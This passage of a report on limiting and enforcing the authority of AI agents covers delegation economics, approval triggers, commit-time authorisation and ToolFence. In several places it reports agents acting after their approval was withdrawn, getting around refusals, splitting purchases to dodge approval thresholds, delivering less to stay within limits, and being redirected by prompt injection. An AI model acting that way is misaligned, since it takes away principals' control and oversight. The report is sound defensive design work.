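The firm could avoid many surprises by forbidding the agent to change the plan at all, but fixed plans often fail. Suppose a plan has five steps, each step works 90% of the time, and a failure in one makes no difference to the others. The chance that all five work is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the plan fails about four times in ten. A plan of twenty such steps succeeds only 12% of the time. If the agent may try one substitute for each failed step, and the substitute also works 90% of the time, both fail only once in a hundred attempts. The five-step plan then succeeds 95% of the time.

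In practice, substitutes help less than this, because they often fail for the same reason as the original step. If few suitable people have joined any survey panel, a second panel will have too few as well. The agent also has to notice that a step has failed before replacing it.

### What experiments on replanning found

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from changing a plan partway through. The agents wrote short programs that carried out many actions in a row. In one condition, each program ran unchanged. In the others, a language model reviewed the program as it ran. Depending on the condition, the model could edit only the details of the next action, such as a file name, or could also replace the rest of the program.

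| Tasks | Completed, program unchanged | Completed, next action editable | Completed, rest of program replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file-handling tasks, reviewer reasons at length (three runs) | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| The same 20 tasks, quick reviewer (four runs) | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 simulated household tasks | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks in other simulated rooms, quick reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
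| 585 tasks using phone and office apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

Allowing the program to be replaced raised the number of file-handling tasks completed by two or three when the reviewer reasoned at length. When it did not, the number stayed the same or fell by up to three. With only 20 tasks, even the gains could be due to chance. Allowing edits to details added one completed task at most, so an approval that lets the agent adjust its steps but not restructure them may capture little of the benefit.

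These differences probably understate the value of replanning, because none of the agents had a truly fixed plan. Whenever a program finished, the agent could look at the results and write another. On the 87 household tasks, with a reviewer that reasoned at length, the initial plan succeeded 79 times if it ran unchanged and 85 times if the reviewer could replace it. Later recovery closed most of that gap. (The sharp fall in completed tasks when Cao and colleagues separated planning from execution also suggests that rigid plans are costly.)

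In one of the successes, an agent with a limit of 100 tool calls was reading student records one at a time. After 88 calls, the reviewer replaced the rest of the program with one that read the records in batches, and the agent finished at call 94. Without this change, the original program ran out of calls before finishing.

Too much replanning can also prevent an agent from finishing. In two failed attempts to sort files by date, the reviewer replaced the program 71 times and 62 times. Ning and colleagues later ran each replacement without further interruption, and about 70% reached the goal. But a rule against repeated changes didn't help overall. In 23 runs where the reviewer had replaced the program, keeping only the first revision turned three successes into failures and no failures into successes.

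The agents had the same tools and permissions in every condition, so the study measures the benefit of replanning, not whether the new plans stayed within anyone's mandate. A principal has to weigh that benefit against the risk that the agent will use its freedom to do something the principal does not want.

### The delegation model

Economists have studied this trade-off since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström introduced a model of a principal who deals with a better-informed agent. The agent's goals differ slightly from the principal's, and the principal cannot correct this by adjusting the agent's pay. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes a principal who commits to a set of permitted decisions and an agent who picks its favourite from that set.

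In the simplest version, the best action for the principal is a number θ between 0 and 1. The agent knows θ, but the principal knows only that every value is equally likely. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

In the survey example, θ could be the right amount to spend, with 0 meaning $0 and 1 meaning $2,000. A bias of 0.1 then means the agent always wants to spend $200 more than it should.

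If the principal fixes the action in advance, the best choice is the midpoint, ½. The expected loss is

∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

If the agent has full freedom, it always takes θ + b. Every decision is wrong by b, so the expected loss is b², or 0.0100 when b = 0.1.

The principal can also set a ceiling c. The agent takes θ + b when that is below the ceiling, which happens when θ is less than c − b. Otherwise it takes c. The expected loss is

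L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

To find the best ceiling, differentiate with respect to c and set the result to zero:

b² − (1 − c)² = 0, so c = 1 − b

The expected loss is then b² − (4/3)b³, which is 0.0087 when b = 0.1.

For the survey, the best ceiling is $1,800, although the right amount is sometimes higher. The ceiling limits the agent's spending whenever θ is above 0.8, and in those cases the right amount averages 0.9, which is equal to the ceiling. A higher ceiling would let the agent overspend more often, and a lower one would make it underspend too much.

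| Bias b | Fixed action | Full freedom | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the agent use what it knows. Full freedom cuts the loss by 88% compared with a fixed action, and adding a ceiling cuts the remaining loss by only 13%. At a bias of 0.3, full freedom is worse than a fixed action, but a ceiling is better than both. At a bias of 0.5, the best ceiling is also 0.5. The agent always wants at least that much, so it always takes the ceiling, and the result is the same as if the principal had fixed the action.

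In this version of the model, no other set of permitted actions does better than a ceiling, but that can change if the agent's bias depends on θ. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that if the bias varies strongly enough with θ, the principal does best to permit just two actions. Alonso and Matouschek give general conditions under which the principal should permit a continuous range. These conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

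### Where AI agents depart from the model

In the model, every action lies on one scale, so a single ceiling can exclude every action that goes too far. But an agent's plans differ in kind as well as amount, so a spending ceiling does not exclude the mass email.

The principal in the model also knows the agent's bias, but nobody knows an AI agent's bias, and the benchmarks suggest it varies by task. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* examines a principal who is unsure what the agent wants and could offer different terms to different agents. If large errors hurt the principal disproportionately enough, the best policy is still to set one ceiling for all agents. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who guards against the worst case without relying on known probabilities. A randomly drawn ceiling is optimal in some versions of that problem.

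A constant bias is also a fairly mild fault. Suppose an agent overspends by $2,000 in one run out of 100 and spends the right amount in the rest. Its expected loss with full freedom is 0.0100, the same as for an agent that always overspends by $200. A ceiling of $2,000 never prevents either agent from spending the right amount, but it reduces the expected loss by two-thirds for the agent with rare large errors and by only 7% for the one with the constant bias. If AI agents mostly behave well and occasionally do something extreme, loose limits are more useful than the basic model implies.

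The agent in the model knows θ from the start, whereas the survey agent had to find out how many suitable people the panel had. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent that has to acquire its information, and find that the best limits can then exclude some actions in the middle of the range. Those actions would suit an agent that had not investigated, so excluding them gives the agent a reason to investigate. It is unclear whether current AI agents would respond to such an incentive, but the result suggests that limits may affect how carefully an agent investigates.

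On many approval screens, unlike in the model, the agent proposes one plan and the principal accepts or rejects it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) describes two earlier results about this arrangement. Dessein showed in 2002 that if the principal cannot choose what happens after a rejection, giving the agent full freedom is better for the principal than keeping a veto, unless their aims conflict severely. Mylovanov showed in 2008 that if the principal can choose the fallback, a veto can work as well as the best set of limits. Before the agent submits a plan, the principal should therefore decide what the agent will do if the principal rejects it.

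The most important difference may be that in the model, the agent has all the useful information. In practice, the firm knows things the agent doesn't, such as which customers the sales team is about to approach. Limiting the agent's choices can't bring that information into the decision, but having the agent ask the firm can.

### When should the agent ask?

Asking takes the principal's time and delays the work, but it prevents losses from actions the principal would have refused. Let p be the chance that the principal would refuse, L the loss if the agent takes an action that the principal would have refused, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected cost of p × L, so the agent should ask when

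p × L > c

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the firm would refuse the mass email. Sending it against the firm's wishes would cost the firm $5,000 in complaints and lost customers, while asking first costs $200 in staff time and delay. The expected loss from sending it without asking is 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500, so the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of refusal is above $200 / $5,000, or 4%, which includes cases where the agent is 95% sure the firm would say yes.

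By contrast, if the purchase from a second panel has a 5% chance of being refused and the firm can lose at most the $1,140 price, the expected loss is at most $57. Asking would cost $200, so it is not worthwhile.

A principal can use the same rule to choose a threshold. Under the survey mandate, the agent had to ask before reporting on fewer than 300 responses. Suppose a report that the firm considered too imprecise would cost it $2,000 by delaying its pricing review. If asking costs $200, the break-even chance of refusal is 10%, so the firm should set the threshold at the number of responses where it thinks there is a 10% chance that it would want more. At 300 responses, the margin of error on a figure of 60% is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 at 500. A firm might well think there was a 10% chance that it would object to the wider margin.

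The principal has some control over the drawbacks of asking for approval. They are smaller if the agent can do other work while it waits, or if it combines several questions in one message. They are larger if frequent requests make the principal read each one less carefully. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Prudentia that considers the user's restrictions during planning, so the agent prefers plans that need fewer approvals. This saves time as long as the restrictions cover the effects that matter. If they do not, the agent will tend to choose plans that nobody reviews.

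### The agent's own estimate

The rule has a serious weakness when the agent applies it, because the agent has to estimate the chance of refusal itself. If the survey agent puts that chance at 3% instead of 30%, it calculates an expected loss of $150 and sends the email without asking.

Underestimating the risk costs the firm much more than overestimating it. An agent that puts the risk at 3% when it is really 30% saves $200 but takes on an expected loss of $1,500, leaving the firm $1,300 worse off on average. If the agent puts the risk at 30% when it is really 3%, it spends $200 to avoid an expected loss of $150, which wastes $50.

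The estimates are also likely to be too low in the cases that matter. An agent that takes a goal as permission, as Operator seems to have done with the eggs, will think refusal unlikely. Even an agent whose estimates are right on average has this problem if it compares many plans and picks the one that looks best. Plans whose risks it has underestimated look better than they are, so it will pick them too often.

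Like the budget, the calculation leaves out burdens on other people unless the firm chooses to count them. If the 40,000 recipients each waste a minute on the email, they lose more than 600 hours in total.

The rule also cannot create permission. If the mandate forbids the email, the agent may not send it, even if it thinks the firm would object only slightly. The rule is more useful to the principal, who can estimate the risks of different kinds of action in advance and write down when the agent must ask.

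### What should trigger a request?

These written conditions are triggers, and the principal can base them on steps, effects, premises or totals.

A trigger based on steps makes the agent ask for approval whenever the plan changes. Software can easily check for changes, and the trigger catches plans that nobody foresaw. But it can produce a lot of requests. In the failed attempt to sort files, the agent replaced its plan 71 times, so a person would have had to approve 71 new plans for a single task. The trigger also misses cases where a step stays the same but its effect changes.

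A trigger based on effects makes the agent ask before it takes actions such as contacting outsiders, disclosing personal data or deleting files. Zhou and Zhang describe policies in which users decide once whether to allow, refuse or be asked about actions with a particular consequence. Such a policy still applies after the agent rewrites its plan. But it is hard to work out an action's effects in advance, especially with an unfamiliar tool.

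Premise triggers matter when the agent is following the plan exactly but circumstances have changed. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message waiting to be sent when the recipient's contact details change or the user withdraws approval. But somebody has to keep checking the premises, and the principal will often hear about a change before the agent does.

A trigger based on totals makes the agent ask when a running sum passes a set level. The table compares one example of each type, applied to separate events in the survey:

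- Steps: ask before any change to the plan.
- Effects: ask before contacting anyone who has not signed up for surveys, or obtaining respondents' names.
- Premises: ask if the firm no longer needs the report for its pricing review.
- Totals: ask before the number of people questioned passes 500.

| What the agent does | Steps | Effects | Premises | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the missing 380 responses from a second approved panel | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
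| Emails all 40,000 past customers | Ask | Ask | Go ahead | Ask |
| Buys the planned responses but has the panel include names | Go ahead | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Continues as planned after the firm cancels the review | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask | Go ahead |
| Repeats an approved purchase of 100 responses until it has 600 | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |

The mass email would set off three of the four triggers, but the last three events would each set off only one. Only the step trigger would interrupt the second panel purchase, which the firm would almost certainly allow. A sensible default is to use effect, premise and total triggers throughout, and to keep step triggers for work where the exact method matters, such as a laboratory procedure.

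### Split purchases

A trigger that applies to each purchase separately is easy to get around. Suppose the firm tells the agent to ask before any purchase of $500 or more. The 380 responses from the second panel cost $1,140, so the agent should ask. But it could buy them in three batches, two of 127 responses for $381 each and one of 126 for $378, and spend the same $1,140 without asking.

The purchase might be split because the agent does so deliberately, because the panel sells responses in small lots, or because three subagents each buy a share without knowing about the others. In any of these cases, the per-purchase trigger adds almost no restriction beyond the overall budget. An agent with $2,000 can spend it all in five purchases of $400.

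The remedy is to add up the purchases, but the firm has to decide which ones to count together. If the trigger adds up spending by supplier, the agent can avoid it by splitting the purchases among three suppliers. If it adds up spending by day, purchases just before and after midnight count separately. The safest total covers the whole mandate, including all spending by subagents.

With a single threshold on that total, the agent would have to ask before every purchase once it had passed the threshold. The firm could instead have the agent ask before its total spending passes $500, $1,000 and $1,500. The agent would then ask at most three times, however it divides its purchases.

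Limits on effects have the same problem. An agent that must ask before emailing more than 100 people can send 400 emails, each to 100 people, without asking.

### Revisions that add up

A principal can also approve a large change without noticing, by agreeing to a series of small ones. People tend to measure each new change against the most recently approved plan rather than the original.

The US Congress faced this problem with weapons programmes. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress when a major weapon's unit cost rises too far above its baseline estimate. According to the Department, programmes could avoid a report by adopting a new baseline shortly before cost growth reached 15%. Congress therefore added a comparison with the original estimate in its defence act for the 2006 financial year. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* sets the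 thresholds and measures growth in constant dollars to exclude inflation.

| Type of breach | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

Suppose a programme's unit cost starts at $100 million and rises by 10% five times. After each rise, the department adopts the new figure as its current baseline.

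| Rise | Unit cost | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.0 million | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | $121.0 million | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | $133.1 million | 10% | 33% (significant breach) |
| 4 | $146.4 million | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | $161.1 million | 10% | 61% (critical breach) |

The cost has risen by 61% in total, but no single rise comes near the 15% threshold. The growth shows only when the cost is compared with the original baseline, first at the third rise and then, more seriously, at the fifth.

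According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the change to the law immediately put 11 programmes that had not previously been in breach into the significant category. The department can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach, so it cannot quietly reset that as well.

The same approach suits an agent's plan. Comparing the plan with the current baseline shows any sudden jump since the principal last looked, and comparing it with the original shows gradual growth. The laboratory's limit on injections rose from 20 to 30, which would have reached the critical level in one revision. If the principal then reviews the whole task and approves it, the new plan can reasonably become the original baseline, but approving one small amendment should not have that effect.

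The weapons programmes also show how a measure can mislead. The department once cut its order for a small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The cost of making each bomb fell slightly, but the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and caused a significant breach. In another case, a helicopter programme reportedly cut its planned order from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. An agent could likewise stay within its limits by quietly delivering less, for example by reporting on 300 responses instead of 500.

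Defence officials and analysts have long blamed cost growth on unrealistically low first estimates, but an agent that sets its own baseline could have an incentive to estimate too high. If it proposes to question 800 people when it needs 500, it can expand the survey by 60% without changing the plan. The principal therefore has to check that the original figures are reasonable, because every later comparison depends on them.

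A baseline for cost would also miss the switch from the panel to the mass email. The firm would need separate baselines for the number of people contacted, the data used and the suppliers involved, and a way to see the latest plan next to the original.

Fresh approval also comes too late if the money has been spent. During the debate on the original law, Senator John Tower compared the reports it required to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". More than half of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015 came after the weapon had entered production. Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will end unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue, but the Congressional Research Service counted only two terminations under that rule by 2016. The Sentinel missile programme breached its threshold in 2024. The Washington Times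 (2026) reported that its estimated cost has risen from $78 billion to at least $141 billion and that it is being restructured.

An agent can do better by checking its forecast spending, instead of its past spending, against a threshold. If it expects to pass the threshold, it should ask before it commits to the purchase that would take it over.

### Approving in stages

Many revisions happen because the principal approved a detailed plan before anyone knew whether it would work. Staged authorisation avoids some of these revisions by having the principal first approve a limited investigation, then review the resulting plan.

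Zhou and Zhang write that an agent may learn which resources and tools it needs only after it has seen some results, so the initial grant has to leave room for discovery while still limiting what the agent can do afterwards. Staging addresses this difficulty. They define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands an earlier grant, so the agent can start with a small mandate and receive a larger one as the facts become clear.

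For the survey, the firm could first approve two days of work and $100. The agent could ask approved panels how many suitable members they have and buy 20 trial responses for $60, but it could not contact customers. It would learn that the first panel has only 120 suitable people, and could look for a second panel before the firm had approved anything larger. The firm would then review a plan that used both panels, so the agent would have no shortage of respondents to make up by sending emails.

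The delegation model gives a rough estimate of how much this can help. If the investigation leaves a range of possible values for θ of width w, a fixed action in the middle of that range has an expected loss of w²/12. Suppose the investigation narrows the right amount to spend from anywhere between $0 and $2,000 to a range of $400, so that w = 0.2. The expected loss from a fixed amount is then 0.0033, less than half the 0.0087 under the best ceiling without an investigation. A ceiling on the narrower range would do no better than the fixed amount, because the agent's remaining information advantage is too small to justify giving it freedom when its bias is 0.1.

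This comparison leaves out the cost of the investigation and assumes the firm learns the true range. If the firm learns it only from the agent, an agent inclined to spend more can exaggerate. The firm should ask for the panels' own quotes and the trial responses, not just the agent's summary.

Weapons programmes also have formal stages. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three milestones that each need approval. Milestone B comes between developing the technology and engineering the weapon for manufacture. A 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. This fits the idea that the second approval is only useful if the investigation has answered the main questions, but it doesn't prove that waiting would have kept costs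 down, since troubled programmes may differ in other ways.

The best place for a new approval is just before the first step that is expensive or hard to undo, because the principal can still refuse then without losing much. Extra approval stages after that point help if the agent will learn something important along the way, but each one adds a review and a delay.

The investigation needs its own limits, because gathering information can do harm. The agent that ran up the $6,531 bill was trying to scan a network, and the one that caused somebody to lose a place on a waiting list was testing how a booking system worked. A rule against changing anything would have stopped the booking test but might not have stopped the scan. The approval for the investigation should therefore also limit how much the agent may spend, which systems it may contact and how heavily it may use them.

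## How can the limits be enforced outside the planner?

A mandate can forbid the mass email, but its wording does not stop an agent that ignores, misreads or forgets it. Putting the mandate in the agent's prompt affects which actions the model proposes, but the software that carries out those actions does not check them against the prompt. Summer Yue told her email agent to wait for her approval, and nothing in her mail account enforced that instruction. A mail server rule that blocked deletions until she approved them would still have worked after the agent lost the instruction.

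The final decision on whether an action is allowed has to come from a control that is independent of the model and can refuse, because what an agent has learned to pursue is not a dependable guide to what its principal authorised. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), neither a prompt nor a policy learned in training is an enforcement point. Training can still make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, leaving fewer for other software to catch.

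### From a proposed action to its effect

An enforcement point receives each action the agent proposes, compares it with the mandate, and either lets it through or refuses. James Anderson described the idea in 1972 under the name "reference monitor". *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a version for agents. The monitor keeps a record, s, of the facts that matter to the policy. When the agent proposes a tool call, t, the monitor holds the call and works out what the record would look like afterwards:

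s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the policy forbids s′, the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old record and sends the agent an explanation. Otherwise the call goes ahead and s′ becomes the new record.

In the survey example, the record might show $360 spent and 120 people questioned. The mass email would raise the number of people to 40,120. The mandate allows 500, so the monitor blocks the email. This check doesn't require information about the agent's reason for sending it.

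Ordinary access control would usually check only whether the agent may use the email account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes checking each action, so the firm could let an agent read a customer list but stop it from emailing the customers. The system can allow an action, block it or send it to a person for review, and it records every decision.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, follows one action through a design for agents that look after a company's servers:

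1. An alert reports errors in a payment system's checkout. One agent reads the logs and gives a summary to a second agent, which plans the repair.
2. The planning agent proposes to restart the checkout software. It has no connection to the live system, so the proposal has to go through a gateway.
3. The gateway's rules require a person's approval for restarts on live systems, so it holds the request.
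4. An engineer sees the exact command and approves it.
5. The gateway forwards the command with a narrow credential.
6. The software that controls the live system checks the command against its own rules and restarts the checkout.

The last check deliberately repeats some of the gateway's work. If an agent bypassed the gateway with a stolen credential, the control software would still block it from deleting the checkout or shutting it down completely. Podala Narasimha designs for the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the agent does. But the paper includes no measurements, so it is unclear how well the combination would work in practice.

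Someone also has to decide what happens after a refusal. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. When a call violates the policy, the system returns the refusal to the agent, which can correct itself without interrupting the user. But some agents try to get around a refusal, as OpenAI's agent may have done at the Australian portal. Podala Narasimha's design halts the agent after repeated refusals and passes the problem to a person.

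### Checking at the moment of effect

An enforcement point can let an unauthorised action through if it checks the action too early. Suppose an agent prepares a software release, and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The files and their destination have not changed, so a check that compares only those will pass, and the release will go ahead without permission.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, a remedy that requires at least one complete justification for an action to hold at the moment the action takes effect. A justification has five parts, which the table applies to an email that the firm in the survey example has agreed to send to 300 past customers.

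| Part | What must be true when the action takes effect | For the email |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The firm approved the email and has not withdrawn its approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The sales team is not running its own campaign to these people |
| Dependencies | The steps that had to come first have finished | Staff have removed everyone who asked not to hear from the firm |
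| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The text and the 300 recipients are the same |
| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this path | The firm has not cancelled the subagent that is sending the email |

The check has four steps:

1. The agent proposes the action. It may point to an approval, but it cannot supply the evidence itself.
2. Trusted software collects signed facts from whichever service is responsible for each one. For example, one service may keep the approvals and another the customer records.
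3. A program called CommitGate looks for one justification in which all five parts hold. If it finds none, it refuses.
4. The service that makes the change repeats the check in the same indivisible operation as the change, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the two.

In step 3, every part has to belong to the same justification, J:

there is a J such that grant(J) ∧ premises(J) ∧ dependencies(J) ∧ binding(J) ∧ eligibility(J)

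A weaker check would look for a live grant, current premises, and so on, without making sure that they belong together. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can go wrong with a ticket, a record of a request that staff are working on. Someone gives approval 3 to change the ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
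|---|---|---|
| Is it still live? | Yes | No |
| Was it for the current version, 8? | No, for version 7 | Yes |

Neither approval permits the change now. But the weaker check allows it, even with no forgery, because it finds a live grant (from approval 3) and a current version (from approval 4). If version 8 had added a customer's report that the fault was back, the agent could close the ticket even though no live approval took that report into account.

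CommitGate avoids this by requiring each fact to carry the identifier of its own justification, which lets it detect that the two facts do not match. If approval 4 were still in force, the change would go ahead on that approval alone, despite the outdated one.

### Approvals that covered something else

The ticket problem appears only in Santos-Grueiro's own tests, but related failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (notices about flaws) for OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor, another programming agent. The developers have since fixed the flaws in all 17.

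In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user of OpenClaw could approve a script, and the approval still worked after somebody had rewritten the script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the product did. OpenClaw could run an approved command in a different folder from the one the user had approved, and Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had chosen. To prevent these 12 cases, the product had to compare the approval with the exact action, because checking that the approval was still in force would not have helped.

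Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection gives no failure rate. But it shows that a product can perform a different action from the one approved, even when the model has made no error.

### How agents behaved when an approval changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent either received no notice, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

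The table shows how many runs without a protected service completed the task through an unauthorised change. Each condition had 36 runs, but Anthropic's systems refused some requests to Claude Fable 5, so its figures cover only the runs that got answers.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
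| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to find out about the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The high numbers in the first column are therefore not mainly a sign of disobedience. In the other 14 runs, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but most models still went ahead in more than half of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of the 14 and Gemma in 13.

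Notifying agents that an approval had been withdrawn greatly reduced failures. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the withdrawal in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none. A principal who withdraws an approval should therefore tell the agent directly, not just update a status page.

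Even a model that checks carefully cannot always prevent the problem. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action, then carry out the action immediately. If the facts change during the pause, the model has no chance to recheck them before the action runs. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of this arrangement, LangChain made 28 unauthorised changes across 23 runs. With the commit-time check added, it made none.

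### Results with protected services

A protected service makes the full check as it applies the change. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix bugs in a program and publish the result, and sometimes silently revoked their approval before they published. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without authority in all 12 runs where the service checked only the files. The protected service blocked all 12 publications that had lost approval and allowed all 12 that still had it.

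The unauthorised versions passed every software test, so anyone judging the agents by their code would have seen nothing wrong. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the official scoring also gave full credit for changes made after the customer's permission had ended.

In 12 unauthorised test cases across three small systems, checking the record just before changing it let nine through, including every case in which the approval disappeared between the check and the change. Services that made the full check as part of the change stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate, so any service that follows the same rules can offer this protection.

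The tests used the same rule to enforce authorisation and to score it, so perfect scores show that the software applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule matched what a principal would want.

Refusals can leave legitimate work unfinished. Each model had 42 runs in which it could have continued legitimately, for instance by getting a fact updated. Qwen did so in 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30. The three stronger models did much better when the instructions named an approved fallback. After losing permission to publish to the live site, they published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

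The check adds less than a millisecond of delay on average compared with a simpler authorisation program. But when 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the record version in the other 15 approvals out of date. A policy that ties approval to the whole record will also block a change if somebody has since edited an irrelevant field.

### What the proofs assume

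Santos-Grueiro proved, in a form that a computer has checked, that every change in the model of the system has a complete justification when it takes effect. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The policy lists every fact that matters to authorisation.
- Every protected change goes through the service that makes the check.
- The check and the change happen as one indivisible step.
- The services that supply the facts are honest and never give two justifications the same identifier.

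The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the actual programs, and they leave out crash recovery. The two prototypes in which different services handled approvals and changes did not meet all the conditions for the strongest result.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Santos-Grueiro reports that a rival project reimplemented the approach and found that it allowed invalid changes in 44.5% of cases. That test used a different policy and included extra requirements, such as rules about where data came from. A system can enforce its own policy perfectly and still fail a test based on a policy that includes different facts.

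### Tying an approval to one exact call

Commit-time authorisation needs approvals that identify exactly what they permit. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway computes a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short code that changes if any detail of the call changes. The approval is valid only for a call with the same hash, and only until it expires. If the firm approves an email to 300 addresses and the agent adds a 301st, the hashes no longer match and the gateway blocks the email.

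A hash covers only what the call contains. If the call refers to a file called "recipients", somebody could add names to the file without changing the call. So the system has to either include the file's contents in the hash, or treat them as a premise and check them again before sending.

The limits can also get lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both restrictions correctly, but the system then gives the agent a general credential that the mail service would accept for any message to anybody. The service needs the restrictions too, unless another enforcement point applies them before the request arrives.

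When one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, neither can keep the other's records from changing. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for the exact action, much like the budget reservations described earlier. It works once and then expires. If the principal withdraws the approval a moment after the service issues the reservation, the agent can still use it until the expiry time. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the action can happen at most

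τ + 2ε

seconds after the service issued it.

A shorter time limit reduces this risk but can block legitimate work. In one test on a desktop computer, 16 workers had a tenth of a second to use each reservation. Almost all the reservations expired first because the program running the workers was too slow. On cloud machines with a separate process for each worker, about 96% of reservations were used in time, and over 99% were when the limit was three-tenths of a second.

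These times suit a program that already has approval and is about to act. The person's approval has to last longer, perhaps an hour or a day, so the facts it was based on have more time to change.

### Letting the agent ask for more authority

Exact approvals make it more likely that a replanning agent will need something nobody has approved. The agent should be able to request it without also being able to grant it. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, separate the two as follows:

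1. The agent proposes a call that its current permissions do not cover. The enforcement point refuses, and records the call as a pending proposal. This does not change what the agent may do.
2. A separate reviewer looks at the proposal, including its exact arguments. The reviewer is a second language model that works apart from the agent.
3. If the reviewer approves, the control software adds a permission for that task, with those arguments and a limited number of uses.
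4. The agent has to propose the call again. The enforcement point checks it against the new permission, as it would any other call.

Nothing the agent reads while working can create a permission. A web page might contain a claim that the user has approved a payment, but the enforcement point treats the claim as data.

Li and colleagues tested this on tasks where the agent's sources or memory contained malicious text meant to redirect it. The agent ran on the model Llama 3.3 70B.

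| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| Without requests for new permissions | 35.8% | 4.8% |
| Without checks on sensitive arguments | 45.0% | 24.0% |

The requests mostly affect how many tasks the agent completes. Without them, it completed fewer than it did with no defence. The checks on arguments provide much of the security. They can distinguish a $100 payment to the right company from a $100 payment to somebody else, which a list of allowed tools cannot.

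The reviewer is a weak point, however. On a benchmark of longer attacks, 20% to 38% still succeeded, depending on the model. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer sometimes approved overly broad permissions when an attack made an action look necessary for the work.

The same thing could happen without an attacker. If the survey agent asked to email past customers because the panel had run out of people, a reviewer might well agree that this was necessary, although the firm had never authorised it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish settling a choice within the authority already granted from expanding that authority. A company directory can settle which Alice the user meant, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob cannot authorise the agent to do so. By the same reasoning, a second model can extend the agent's authority only if the principal has given that model the power to do so. The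 firm would be safer letting the reviewer approve a second panel on the supplier list and deciding for itself whether to contact customers.

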